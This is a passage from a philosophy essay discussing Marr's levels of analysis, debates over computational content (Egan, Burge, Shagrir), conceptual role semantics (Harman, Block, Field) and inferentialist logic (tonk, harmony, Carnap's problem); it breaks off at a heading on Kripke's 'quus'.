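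All of this belongs to the computational level, because it concerns which function suits the task and why. The next questions are how to compute the function and how to record the results. Subtracting a narrow blur from a wide one gives almost the same pattern as ∇²*G* if the wide blur is about 1.6 times as wide as the narrow one. Marr's scheme records each short stretch of zero-crossings by its position, orientation and slope.

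At the implementational level, Marr proposed that certain cells in the retina carry the positive values of the filtered image and others carry the negative values. When two neighbouring cells of opposite kinds are both active, a zero-crossing must lie between them, and a later cell that fired only when both did could detect it. The engineer Graham Nudd built a silicon chip that computes the same function at the speed of television pictures. Marr compared the filter's predicted output with published recordings from cells responding to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar, and found a very good qualitative match. This supports his view of the retina, but it does not establish that later cells detect zero-crossings.

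### Egan and the mathematical reading

Many philosophers identify the computational level with the level of content, a reading that Pylyshyn's label "semantic" encourages. On this reading, the computational level describes edge detection as going from representations of light to representations of edges. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, object that this would make Marr's theory trivial. Neuroscientists already knew that some cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines, and Marr was trying to add to that knowledge.

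The philosopher Frances Egan holds that Marr added mathematics. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. The mathematical content of the filter's inputs and outputs consists of numbers, namely the values in an array and their rates of change. Cognitive content concerns things that matter to the creature's abilities, such as light and edges. Egan thinks that only mathematical content belongs to the computational theory proper. The same filter would compute the same function in an ear, or in a brain kept alive in a vat. On her view, saying that one of the filter's states "represents an edge" is a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability to see.

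Egan's reading fits the filter well. Marr refused to call zero-crossings edges, and he complained that physiologists called certain cells blob detectors although they also responded to lines and edges. He also wrote that a frog detects small, moving black spots rather than flies.

Egan illustrates the freedom she allows theorists with an imaginary device called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. An exact duplicate exists on Twin Earth, a distant planet where light behaves differently, and there the same states vary with shadows. The mathematical theory applies to both devices. An author selling one textbook on both planets could say that the states represent "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. Readers would find this awkward, but Egan thinks it would be no less scientifically respectable than talk of edges. The choice depends on what the readers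 want explained.

Noam Chomsky goes further and denies that Marr's "representations" represent anything. Egan replies that scientists need some notion of representation to connect their theories with abilities such as seeing where things are, because people describe those abilities in terms of content from the start.

### Burge and the perceiver's surroundings

The philosopher Tyler Burge used Marr's work in 1986 to argue against individualism, roughly the view that the nature of a creature's mental states does not depend on its surroundings. On Burge's reading, Marr's theory attributes contents to perceptual states, and those contents depend on what normally causes the states in the perceiver's environment. Visua and its duplicate would then represent different things, although they are physically identical. Shagrir's *Content Computation and Externalism* lists several philosophers who agree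 with Burge that the theory attributes contents but disagree with him about this dependence. Gabriel Segal, for example, thinks the contents are narrow, meaning that physical duplicates must share them.

Burge's reading doesn't fit the filter considered alone, for the same reasons that favour Egan's. It fits the next stage better, where the visual system combines zero-crossings from filters of different sizes. Marr calls the inference from the structure of an image to the structure of the world the heart of visual perception. The conclusion of such an inference is a true or false claim about surfaces or lighting. The Necker cube also supports Burge's reading, since Marr thinks a good explanation must mention the two cubes the drawing could depict.

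Egan can explain much of this without content. In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she says that a complete theory has an "ecological component" made up of general facts about the organism's normal surroundings. For example, zero-crossings at several scales tend to coincide with physical boundaries. Together with the mathematics, these facts explain why the filter helps an animal to see.

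Mistakes are harder for Egan to handle. In poor light, a person may take a shadow for the edge of an object while the filter computes the same function as always. On her view, the person's visual state is mistaken only relative to a gloss that assigns it the content "edge". She accepts that the abilities scientists set out to explain involve representing and misrepresenting, but she denies that the explanation must involve them too. This is consistent, but it means the theory proper can describe what happens in poor light without counting it as an error, which many vision scientists would consider a large omission.

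### Shagrir on why the function suits the task

Shagrir accepts that the theory specifies a mathematical function and that the contents of cells in the retina explain nothing at the computational level. But he and Bechtel think Egan leaves out half of that level, which is Marr's question of why the system computes this function. They answer that the computation matches the world. Light from a scene changes sharply along the boundaries of objects, so a system that detects sharp changes in the image will tend to find boundaries, while one that raised the intensities to some power would not.

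Stereo vision makes the role of the environment clearer. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the brain uses the differences to judge depth, but it must first match the items that come from the same object. With four dots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, but only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the system follows two rules. Each dot may pair with at most one dot in the other image, and the difference in position between paired dots must vary smoothly almost everywhere.

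These rules work because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and the surfaces of objects are mostly smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel ask us to imagine a world of spiky objects. There would be no reason to expect a brain that followed the same rules there to find the correct pairs. An account of neurons and algorithms would explain how the brain computes the pairing, but not why the pairing is right.

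This objection applies more to Egan's earlier writings than to her later ones. *How to Think about Mental Content* counts facts about the environment, which she calls the ecological component, as part of the theory proper. She and Shagrir therefore now agree that a theory of the edge detector needs both the mathematics and the facts about light and surfaces.

They still disagree about how to determine which function a device computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes an electrical gate whose output is high unless both of its inputs are low. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes "or". If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so it computes "and". Suppose the gate receives signals from two pressure sensors and controls a mechanical arm. Shagrir argues that the "or" reading explains the arm's behaviour when high voltage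 represents pressure, and the "and" reading explains it when low voltage does. The content of the voltages would then help determine which function the gate computes, and Egan could not treat content as a mere gloss on the computation.

The edge detector is less vulnerable to this kind of reversal. If we read every intensity as darkness instead of brightness, all the filter's outputs change sign, but the function and the locations of the zero-crossings stay the same. But suppose that nerve cells fire in proportion to the logarithm of light intensity. We could take the filter's inputs to be the firing rates or the intensities they encode. These two readings assign the cells different functions, even though the cells behave the same way under both.

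A theorist could choose between these readings by checking how firing relates to light. Egan would regard that as a correlation, which requires no content. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she similarly concedes that researchers must look for a stimulus or behaviour related to a neural signal to identify the states that take part in a computation. But she holds that they can test which features a state tracks without assuming that the state is about any of them. Shagrir needs a case in which every such correlation is known and the function is still undetermined until someone adds content. The gate is not yet such a case, since high voltage correlates with pressure in one arrangement and with its absence in the other.

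### McClamrock's objection and the defence

All these readings assume that the three levels are well defined. McClamrock argues that Marr treated two separable changes as one. The first is breaking a part into smaller parts, and the second is describing a part as it is in itself instead of by its role in a larger system. In an engine, the same valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it simply a valve ignores its role without breaking it into smaller parts.

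A computer may run several layers of programs between the task and the circuits, and the number of layers varies between machines. McClamrock sees no reason to assume that the brain has just three. He proposes that we can ask Marr's three questions at every level of organisation. For example, a cell that serves as hardware for edge detection also has its own computational level. It fires when two neighbouring retinal cells are both active, so it computes "and", and it does so because a zero-crossing lies between the two neighbours. We can then ask how it combines its inputs, and which membranes and chemicals carry out the computation.

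McClamrock's proposal also defuses a dispute from the 1980s. The psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart proposed models built from networks of simple units. Donald Broadbent replied that these models described only the implementation, while McClelland and Rumelhart insisted that they were at the algorithmic level. If there are many levels of organisation, both sides may be describing algorithms.

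Bechtel and Shagrir defend Marr by treating his levels as ways of analysing a system, with no claim about how many layers of parts it has. They argue that each kind of analysis contributes something the others cannot. For example, knowing every part of a mechanism is not enough to explain what it does, because the same parts can do different things when organised differently. In one common pattern, two components inhibit each other. In computer models of gene regulation, this arrangement can act as a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal becomes much weaker. The pattern explains this behaviour, and the explanation holds for many kinds of parts. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, reaches a similar position by restating the levels as questions about what a mechanism does and why, how it does it, and where each operation takes place.

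This defence comes close to accepting McClamrock's proposal, since questions of this kind apply to a mechanism of any size. It is less secure as an account of what Marr meant. In *Vision*, he introduces levels with the example of a bottle of gas and its particles, which are a whole and its parts. Marr (1976) had also counted four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, separating the choice of mechanisms from the hardware that realises them. The three questions are useful even if Marr never quite settled how many levels there were or why.

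### Marr and Hofstadter

Hofstadter also used a gas to introduce levels, but he placed meaning at a higher level than Marr did. In his ant colony, meaning appears only when ants form teams large enough to count as symbols. For Marr, vision "goes symbolic almost immediately", at the zero-crossings, where the system replaces a continuous array of intensities with separate items that have a position and an orientation. A zero-crossing segment may involve only a handful of cells, and the system detects it at a level far below anything Hofstadter would call a thought. However, Hofstadter's symbols are concepts that trigger one another, whereas Marr's are elements of a description that later stages of vision can use.

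Marr and Hofstadter also recommend working in opposite directions, with Hofstadter starting from the bottom. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, because nobody can understand the shape of a feather without some aerodynamics. He also complained that artificial intelligence researchers had long mistaken programs that perform a task for theories of the task. Copycat is open to this complaint. Its designers explain in detail how it reaches the answer `hjkk`, but they give no separate account, comparable to the conditions on a fair bill, of what makes one analogy better than another. Hofstadter could reply that such an account may not exist, since a letter puzzle may have several good answers, unlike a bill, which has one correct total.

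## Meaning as a symbol's role in an individual's thinking

Hofstadter suggested that symbols have meaning because of how they trigger other symbols. Conceptual role semantics, the psychological form of inferential-role semantics, is a stricter version of this idea. Its supporters hold that a symbol's meaning depends on its role in a person's reasoning, not on mere association.

### From use to inference

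The theory has its roots in a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". Taken literally, the remark covers too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* lists several counterexamples. Hammers have a use but no meaning, and so do the words "um" and "abracadabra". Inferential theorists reply that only one kind of use matters, namely use in inference. In a simplified example, people who understand "brother" are prepared to make inferences like these:

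- from "Sam is a male sibling" to "Sam is a brother"
- from "Sam is a brother" to "Sam has parents"

"Vixen" has a different role, because people infer it from "female fox" and infer "mammal" from it.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman shifted the focus from how people use symbols in conversation to how they use them in thought. In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, he distinguished using symbols to communicate from using them to calculate (Harman, 1987). Someone adding a column of figures is not normally communicating, and reports the total only afterwards. Harman takes calculation to be the basic use and treats concepts as symbols in a "language of thought". In his view, words get their meanings from the concepts and thoughts that people use them to express.

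Harman assigns roles to concepts, not to whole beliefs. You have probably never believed that you once bathed in Coca-Cola, and such a belief has no regular job in anyone's thinking. It has a content because the concepts in it have jobs elsewhere. The philosopher Ned Block starts from sentences, since people infer one sentence from another and do not infer single words. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, proposed these definitions:

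role of a sentence *S* = ⟨the inferences that lead to *S*, the inferences that lead from *S*⟩

role of a word *w* = the set of the roles of all the sentences that contain *w*

The two starting points conflict less than they seem to. Block counts inferences people would make as well as those they do make, and anyone who came to believe in the Coca-Cola bath would infer that they had been sticky.

### A symbol inside a machine

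An example from Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, shows how rules of operation could give a symbol its meaning. Imagine a system that stores the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow expresses the "if … then" of elementary logic if the stored sentence has effects like these:

- When the system also contains "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to write "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL".
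- When it also contains "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to write "FELIX IS NOT A CAT" and to avoid writing "FELIX IS A CAT".
- When it receives the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?", it tends to search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

If the system also tended to write "FELIX IS A CAT" whenever it contained "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL", the arrow would mean something closer to "if and only if", even though its shape would be the same. Block makes the same point with the string `CDAOTG`, which yields "CAT" in a device that reads only the odd-numbered characters and "DOG" in one that reads only the even-numbered ones. Even a picture of an equilateral triangle can represent triangles in general if the processes that use it do not depend on its sides being equal.

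A symbol's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that bear on inference, decisions and the like. Happy thoughts may improve a person's health, but Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, excludes such effects because they have nothing to do with meaning. His 1986 paper compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects of herring that bear on human dining. A theorist must describe the causes and effects in a symbol's conceptual role without mentioning what the symbols mean, since otherwise the theory would be circular.

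Harman attempts such a description for logical symbols, based on what a thinker finds obvious. Suppose a symbol N turns any thought P into another thought, N(P). For N to express "not", N(P) must be obviously inconsistent with P, and the thinker must be strongly disposed to accept N(P) on accepting anything else obviously inconsistent with P. The same must hold with P and N(P) exchanged. Inconsistency alone is not enough, because "the wall is green" is inconsistent with "the wall is red" without being its negation. Nobody infers "the wall is green" from "the wall is blue", whereas "the wall is not red" follows from either. Harman stresses that these are only tendencies, because people sometimes keep beliefs they know to be inconsistent when they see no good way to choose between them.

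### Short-armed and long-armed roles

A short-armed role includes only what is inside the thinker, whereas a long-armed role also includes the things the thinker perceives and acts on. Writers draw the boundary of the short-armed role in slightly different places. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts only links among words or thoughts as short-armed. Block's short-armed roles extend to the skin, so they include signals from the eyes and commands to the muscles, but not the objects a person sees or handles.

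Harman's roles are long-armed, extending beyond inference to perception and action. He holds that one concept counts as the concept of red partly because of its role in perceiving red objects, and another as the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. Inference matters even for colour concepts, since people treat green as a sign that some fruits are unripe and infer that a red object is not also green. It matters more for concepts of number and shape, and may be the whole role of "because".

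Supporters argue that responding to the world is not enough for meaning. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature but understands nothing about it. To have the concept of red, a thinker must apparently respond to red things and also know that they are coloured and not blue. This is a good reason to think that understanding requires inference, but it leaves open whether inference determines what the concept is about. An opponent could accept the requirement and still hold that the concept refers to red things because of the thinker's connections with them.

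Block doubts that long-armed roles offer a real alternative to a theory of reference. Suppose you overhear a conversation about Aristotle and misunderstand most of it. Nearly everything you believe about Aristotle is now false, but your beliefs are still about him. To explain this, Harman would apparently have to extend the role of your word "Aristotle" to the speaker, then to the speaker's sources, and so on back to ancient Greece. If we divide this role at the skin, the inner part is a short-armed role and the outer part looks like what a familiar theory of reference describes. Harman could accept the division but deny that the inner part is a kind of meaning in its own right. He and Block would then agree about which connections matter but disagree about whether the internal ones deserve separate treatment.

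### Field's probabilities and Frege's puzzle

The philosopher Hartry Field gave the theory a precise form in 1977. He used subjective probabilities, which measure a person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. On his account, as Fodor and Lepore explain in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, the role of your thought that it is raining depends on how likely you would find rain on the supposition that the streets are wet, that the sun is out, that elephants have wings, and so on for every other thought you can have. Two sentences *A* and *B* have the same role for a thinker if and only if

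P(*A* | *C*) = P(*B* | *C*) for every other sentence *C*,

where P(*A* | *C*) is the thinker's probability for *A* on the supposition that *C*.

For example, a student has come across the names "Cicero" and "Tully" but does not know that they belong to the same Roman orator. The student regards 100 cases as equally likely. In 40 of them, a plaque in the town of Arpinum honours Cicero as a native. Cicero was born there in 30 of the 40 cases with a plaque and in 20 of the 60 without one. The student sees no connection between the plaque and Tully, who was born there in half of the cases with a plaque and half of those without.

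| Sentence | No supposition | Supposing there is a plaque | Supposing there is no plaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero was born in Arpinum | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 20/60 ≈ 0.33 |
| Arpinum was Cicero's birthplace | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 20/60 ≈ 0.33 |
| Tully was born in Arpinum | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 30/60 = 0.50 |

The student is equally confident in all three sentences, but the plaque raises the probability of the two sentences about Cicero and leaves the one about Tully unchanged. One such difference is enough to give "Cicero was born in Arpinum" and "Tully was born in Arpinum" different roles. To show that the two sentences about Cicero have the same role, we would have to compare them on every other supposition too.

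The student's situation is an instance of Frege's puzzle, named after the German logician Gottlob Frege. The puzzle is how two names for one thing can differ in meaning. The student can rationally believe something of Cicero while doubting it of Tully, so these names, like "cordate" and "renate", can refer to the same thing and still differ in meaning. Role theorists answer that the names differ in meaning because they enter into different inferences. They say the same of "table salt" and "sodium chloride", and of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus.

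Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, devised a harder case. Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe that London is pretty, which he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty", without realising that London is Londres. If we translate "Londres" as "London" when we report his beliefs, he seems to contradict himself, although he has made no mistake in logic. Block rejects the translation because the two names have different roles for Pierre. This removes the contradiction, but it makes a standard translation correct for some people's beliefs and incorrect for others'.

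Field's criterion runs into trouble once the student becomes certain that Cicero was Tully. The two names then receive the same probabilities on every supposition to which the student gives any chance, so they seem to have merged in meaning. To keep them apart, we would have to consider suppositions that the student now rules out, such as that Cicero was not Tully. But the usual formula for conditional probability,

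P(*A* | *C*) = P(*A* and *C*) / P(*C*),

would require dividing by zero. A defender of the criterion must therefore treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones.

The criterion also applies only within one mind. Suppose a historian thinks such plaques are unreliable, and this one would raise the probability of a birth in Arpinum only from 0.50 to 0.55. The historian might mean something different by "Cicero", or might just know more about plaques. Philosophers call this the problem of collateral information. According to Block, this problem made Field doubt that anyone could compare roles between people, so he gave great weight to reference as a second factor in meaning. The student and the historian refer to the same man, which explains how they can disagree about him despite their different probabilities. Field later became sceptical about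 reference as well, and in 1984 he suggested abandoning meaning and content altogether.

Nobody could reason by consulting a full list of conditional probabilities. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion of them, since thirty sentences can be true or false in 2³⁰ combinations. Block objects that probabilities describe how people weigh hypotheses but not how they think of new ones. When evidence counts against an idea, people often invent a variant of it, and Block regards this as part of the idea's role. Field's criterion is therefore better as an exact statement of when two sentences differ for a thinker than as a description of how people think.

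### What the theory explains

Block's 1986 paper lists eight things that a theory of meaning for psychology should explain. He admits that they "were chosen to flatter the theory I have in mind", so the list is not a neutral test. But it includes questions that many other theories do not address.

One question is why "cat" has a meaning and "glurg" does not. Block's answer is that "cat" has an appropriate role in people's thinking and "glurg" does not, a causal difference that scientists could study. One could answer instead that sentences containing "cat" have truth conditions, the circumstances in which they are true, but this leaves open what gives them those conditions. Block's answer also explains how understanding a word can have physical effects. A contestant who knows what "transmogrify" means may win a holiday on a quiz show, although meanings seem to be abstract things that cannot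 cause anything. In Block's view, to grasp the meaning is to have a symbol with a certain causal role in one's brain, and a difference in that role can change what one does.

Block's best example of learning comes from his first physics course, where he met "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once. He learned how the new terms relate to one another, how some of them relate to familiar terms, and how to calculate the right answers to problems, but nobody defined the terms in words he already knew.

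A simple problem shows how closely such terms depend on one another. A force of 6 newtons pushes a 2-kilogram trolley from rest along a smooth track. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the trolley accelerates at 3 metres per second per second. After one second it is moving at 3 metres per second, and its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules. It has travelled 1.5 metres, and multiplying the force by this distance also gives 9 joules. A student who can move between "force", "mass" and "energy" in these ways seems to understand the words, even without being able to define any of them except by using the others.

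The example also supports Block's reply to an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that people learn a word by testing hypotheses about its meaning, which they must state in concepts they already have. Since few words have definitions, a child who learns "chase" must match it with an inner symbol that already means the same. Most concepts would then be innate, apparently including the concepts of zippers and enzymes. Block denies that the hypotheses have to be definitions, because learners can also form hypotheses about how a new term works in reasoning. He accepts that people may sometimes link a new word to a concept they already have, but the physics course makes it implausible that they always learn words this way.

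A symbol's role can also account for the difference between written words and thoughts. Like Hofstadter, Block thinks that printed words derive their meaning from symbols in readers' brains. He calls the words' meaning inherited and the brain symbols' meaning autonomous. His model is a computer that displays decimal numerals but calculates in binary. When someone types 3 + 4, the machine converts the numerals to 11 and 100, adds them to get 111, and displays 7. The binary numerals have their role because of what the machine does with them, and the decimal numerals have the same role indirectly, because they affect one another through the binary ones. Similarly, "cat" on a page has its role through the symbols in readers' brains.

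This account avoids an endless series of inner readers because the circuits operate on the binary numerals without interpreting them. The philosopher John Searle would deny that the numerals mean anything to the machine. He thinks that autonomous meaning comes from the causal powers of the human brain, or from equivalent powers in something else, and that a theory of meaning cannot explain it further. Block replies that we should properly explore the alternatives before accepting such a limit. Block's computer example explains how one set of symbols can inherit a role from another, but it does not by itself settle whether the right role is enough for autonomous meaning.

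### Narrow and wide content

Suppose that Block and a stranger are crossing a road and each thinks, "I am in danger of being run over." In one sense they have the same thought, and it makes both of them jump aside, but one thought is about Block and the other is about the stranger. Block says that the two thoughts have the same narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker, but different wide content, which also depends on which people or things the thought is about.

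The reverse can happen within one person. "I am in danger" and "Ned Block is in danger" have the same wide content when Block thinks them, because both attribute danger to him. But if he has forgotten who he is and believes he is Napoleon, only the first will make him jump. Despite its name, wide content as Block defines it therefore does not include everything in narrow content, because it leaves out how a thinker represents a thing.

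Narrow content is usually better for explaining behaviour, as Block's jump illustrates. But wide content can be more useful when how a person represents something makes no difference. If people tend to avoid open spaces however they describe them, we can predict that Fred will avoid Copley Square without knowing whether he thinks of it by name.

Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the mistake of assuming that something with content remains after we remove a thought's connections with the world. Subtracting colour from redness does not leave colourless redness. Block answered that his theory does not require narrow content to be a kind of content. It could be one of the things that determine content and still help explain why people act as they do. Block thus keeps the psychological explanation, but he concedes that role might not be enough for a thought to be about anything.

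### Whether the two factors fit together

Block himself holds a two-factor theory. The internal factor is short-armed role, which supplies narrow content. The external factor relates symbols to the things they refer to, and sentences to the conditions under which they are true. In an example from Block's 1998 article, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" share the external factor, since Superman is Clark Kent, but differ in the internal one.

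Having two factors lets Block answer objections that assume a symbol's role must account for all of its meaning. Fodor mocked theories on which the meaning of a sentence is a procedure for handling symbols. Such a procedure might tell a machine to look for "Napoleon won at Waterloo" in a certain library book, but the search would lead only to more words, not to Napoleon himself. Block assigns the connection with Napoleon to the external factor. Similarly, he holds that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, could share a concept of water with other people because it referred to the same stuff, even though her thoughts about water had few of the links with sight and sound that theirs had.

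Fodor and Ernest Lepore pointed out in 1992 that the division creates a new problem, which is to explain what connects the two factors. They asked why there could not be a sentence with the inferential role of "Water is greenish" that is true if and only if 3 is a prime number. People who accepted the sentence might change their minds after holding a glass of water up to the light and seeing that it was clear. But the sentence would be true whatever colour the water was, because 3 is prime, so it is hard to see what anyone could mean by it.

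Block replies that his theory does not restrict which roles go with which truth conditions. He thinks anyone who accepts that sentences have both can ask what the restrictions are, whether or not they regard the two as factors of meaning. This is true, but the question is more pressing for Block than for his opponents because he identifies meaning with the pair. Unless something restricts the pairs, his theory allows meanings that no one could have. Harman does not face the problem in this form, since a long-armed role includes both the inferences about water and the connection with water.

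Block gave part of a better answer in his 1986 paper, where he argued that a word's role determines how it refers, though not what it refers to. Kripke asked people to imagine that Moses did none of the things the Bible reports, and was instead a fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most people conclude that Moses did not do those things, not that he never existed. Block takes this to reveal the role of names in our thinking. We use "Moses" for the person with the right causal connection to our use of the name, even if our descriptions of him are wrong. Similarly, the role of "water" could make it a word for whatever liquid its users are connected with. That might be a different liquid on Twin Earth, but it could not be the number 3.

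If this is right, the role of "Water is greenish" would rule out the truth condition that Fodor and Lepore suggested. But Block's evidence consists of judgements about whom a name refers to, and he requires theorists to describe roles without using the notions of meaning or reference. He has not explained how to describe this part of a name's role that way.

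## Meaning as correct inference, from logical rules to Brandom

Block's psychological theory explains meaning by the inferences people tend to make, which makes mistakes hard to account for. On Block's account, if a machine freely inferred "Felix is a cat" from "Felix is an animal", its arrow would mean something close to "if and only if". Yet people often make the same inference with the English word "if", and a logic teacher tells them that they have reasoned badly, not that they mean something different by the word. Some inferential theorists, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normativists, therefore hold that meaning consists in the inferences one ought to make or may make. Logical words support this view best because their correct inferences are few and exact.

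### "And" and "tonk"

In the 1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen gave each logical word two kinds of rule. An introduction rule specifies when one may infer a sentence containing the word, and an elimination rule specifies what one may infer from such a sentence. The rules for "and" are:

- Introduction: from *A* together with *B*, infer "*A* and *B*".
- Elimination: from "*A* and *B*", infer *A*; from "*A* and *B*", infer *B*.

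If correct inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, these rules determine when "*A* and *B*" is true. When *A* and *B* are both true, the introduction rule leads to "*A* and *B*", so it must also be true. When either is false, "*A* and *B*" must be false, since otherwise an elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. Someone who has mastered the rules seems to need nothing more to understand "and".

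The logician Arthur Prior objected in 1960 that if rules were enough to create a meaning, anyone could create one by writing down rules. He invented the word "tonk":

- Introduction: from *A*, infer "*A* tonk *B*".
- Elimination: from "*A* tonk *B*", infer *B*.

With these rules, one can argue as follows:

1. Grass is green. (premise)
2. Grass is green tonk the moon is square. (from 1, by introduction)
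3. The moon is square. (from 2, by elimination)

Any sentence could replace "the moon is square", so everything follows from everything. Prior concluded that rules alone cannot give a word its meaning. One natural conclusion is that we must know what a word means before we can judge which inferences with it are correct.

Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that "tonk" has no meaning because its rules interfere with those of other words. He required new rules to extend a language conservatively. Suppose that *L* is the original language and *L*′ is the language with the new word and its rules. The extension is conservative if and only if every inference between sentences of *L* that is valid in *L*′ was already valid in *L*. "Tonk" fails because it lets us infer a sentence about the moon from a sentence about grass. Neither sentence contains "tonk", and the inference was not valid in *L*. "And" passes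 because its rules let us infer only *A* and *B* from "*A* and *B*", and we already needed both to infer "*A* and *B*".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* explains that Belnap's test concerns whether any connective with the stated rules exists. Whether there is only one is a separate question. For "and", there is only one. If "&" obeys the same rules, then from "*A* and *B*" we can infer *A* and *B* separately, and from these "*A* & *B*". We can also infer "*A* and *B*" from "*A* & *B*" in the same way, so the two connectives are interchangeable in inference.

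Conservativeness depends on the language one starts with. "Tonk" passes the test in a language where everything already follows from everything, because it adds nothing there. The British philosopher Michael Dummett looked for a fault in the rules themselves. According to *Logical Metainferentialism* (2026), he used "harmony" for a match between a word's introduction and elimination rules that marks it as having a coherent meaning. If we introduce "*A* and *B*" and immediately eliminate it, we get back one of the sentences we started with, whereas doing the same with "*A* tonk *B*" gives us *B* when we started only with *A*.

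Harmony has a surprising consequence for "not". The usual rules for "if" are that one may infer "if *A* then *B*" after deriving *B* from the supposition *A*, and may infer *B* from *A* together with "if *A* then *B*". They are not strong enough to prove

((*A* → *B*) → *A*) → *A*,

where → means "if … then". Once we add the classical rules for "not", the formula becomes provable, although it doesn't contain "not". Hjortland and Standefer, in *Inferentialism Structure Conservativeness*, report that Dummett, Dag Prawitz and others took such failures to show that the classical rules fix no content at all. Few people would conclude that mathematicians who use classical logic don't know what they mean by "not". The failure also depends on how one writes the rules. If arguments may have several conclusions at once, the rules for "if" prove the formula without help. Harmony explains well what is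 wrong with "tonk", but it is a less reliable judge of ordinary words.

### Carnap's problem

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 that "and" is an unusually easy case. A valuation assigns "true" or "false" to each sentence of a language. It is compatible with a logic if no argument valid in that logic has true premises and a false conclusion. The valuation on which every sentence is true is compatible with classical logic, because it makes no conclusion false. The valuation on which the only true sentences are those provable by logic alone is also compatible, because whatever follows from provable sentences is itself provable.

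| Sentence | Ordinary valuation, on a wet day | Every sentence true | Only provable sentences true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | true | true | false |
| It is not raining | false | true | false |
| It is raining or it is not raining | true | true | true |
| It is raining and it is not raining | false | true | false |

"And" follows its usual truth table in all three columns. But when every sentence is true, adding "not" to a true sentence doesn't make it false, and when only the provable sentences are true, an "or" sentence can be true although both its parts are false. The rules of proof apparently don't determine which of these patterns our words follow. This threatens the view that rules of use determine ordinary truth conditions, which Murzi and Topey's *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?* calls moderate inferentialism.

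One repair allows arguments to have any number of conclusions, including none. Such an argument is good if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. In classical logic, the argument from "it is raining" and "it is not raining" to no conclusion is then good, which means that the premises are never both true. The argument from no premises to those two sentences as conclusions is also good, which means that at least one of them is always true. This rules out both deviant valuations. Critics reply that nobody argues this way, and that a learner would already have to understand "or" to follow the instruction "at least one of these".

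Another repair adds rules for denial to the rules for assertion. For example, whoever asserts "it is raining" must be prepared to deny "it is not raining". This rule excludes the valuation on which every sentence is true, since the assertion would then be correct and the denial incorrect. Another rule says that whoever denies both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" must also deny "it is raining or it is not raining", which excludes the valuation on which only provable sentences are true. Critics suspect that denying a sentence is just asserting its negation. Defenders answer that denying is something a speaker does with a whole sentence, whereas "not" can occur inside a longer one, as in "if it is not raining, we can walk".

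Murzi and Topey prefer to keep ordinary arguments but apply a stricter test to rules that lead from arguments to arguments. Proof by cases is one such rule. If *C* follows from *A* and also from *B*, it follows from "*A* or *B*". Let *A* and *C* both be "it is raining", let *B* be "it is not raining", and consider the valuation on which only provable sentences are true. Neither the argument from *A* to *C* nor the one from *B* to *C* leads from truth to falsehood, since *A* and *C* are the same sentence and *B* is false. But "*A* or *B*" is true and *C* is false, so the rule leads from two acceptable arguments to an unacceptable one. Murzi and Topey exclude this valuation by requiring each rule to preserve acceptability on each individual valuation. They exclude the valuation on which everything is true by treating the logician's sign for a contradiction as punctuation that marks a dead end,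 not as a sentence that could be true.

Denis Bonnay and Dag Westerståhl instead restrict the valuations in advance. They require that at least one sentence be false and that the truth value of a compound sentence depend only on the truth values of its parts. Murzi and Topey object that this assumes facts about meaning that the rules were supposed to determine.

The usual inference rules also need strengthening if they are to fix the meaning of "everything". Suppose that the only people are Ann, Bob and Cy, but "everyone" covers just Ann and Bob. If the language has no name for Cy, the usual rules may never take us from a truth to a falsehood. Vann McGee answers, and Murzi and Topey agree, that the rules are open-ended, meaning that they must stay correct whatever words we add to the language. If we add the name "Cy" and a predicate "zed" that is true of Ann and Bob alone, "Everyone is zed"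 is true and "Cy is zed" is false. This breaks the rule that what holds of everyone holds of each person we can name.

The inferentialist can therefore recover the ordinary truth conditions, but only by adding to the rules found in logic textbooks. The additions plausibly describe what competent speakers do, since people deny things as well as assert them and don't give up logic when they learn a new name. The problem is less urgent for someone who thinks a word's meaning simply is its inferential role. That theorist can leave truth conditions aside for now, but must eventually explain why inference should have anything to do with truth.

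### Kripke's "quus"

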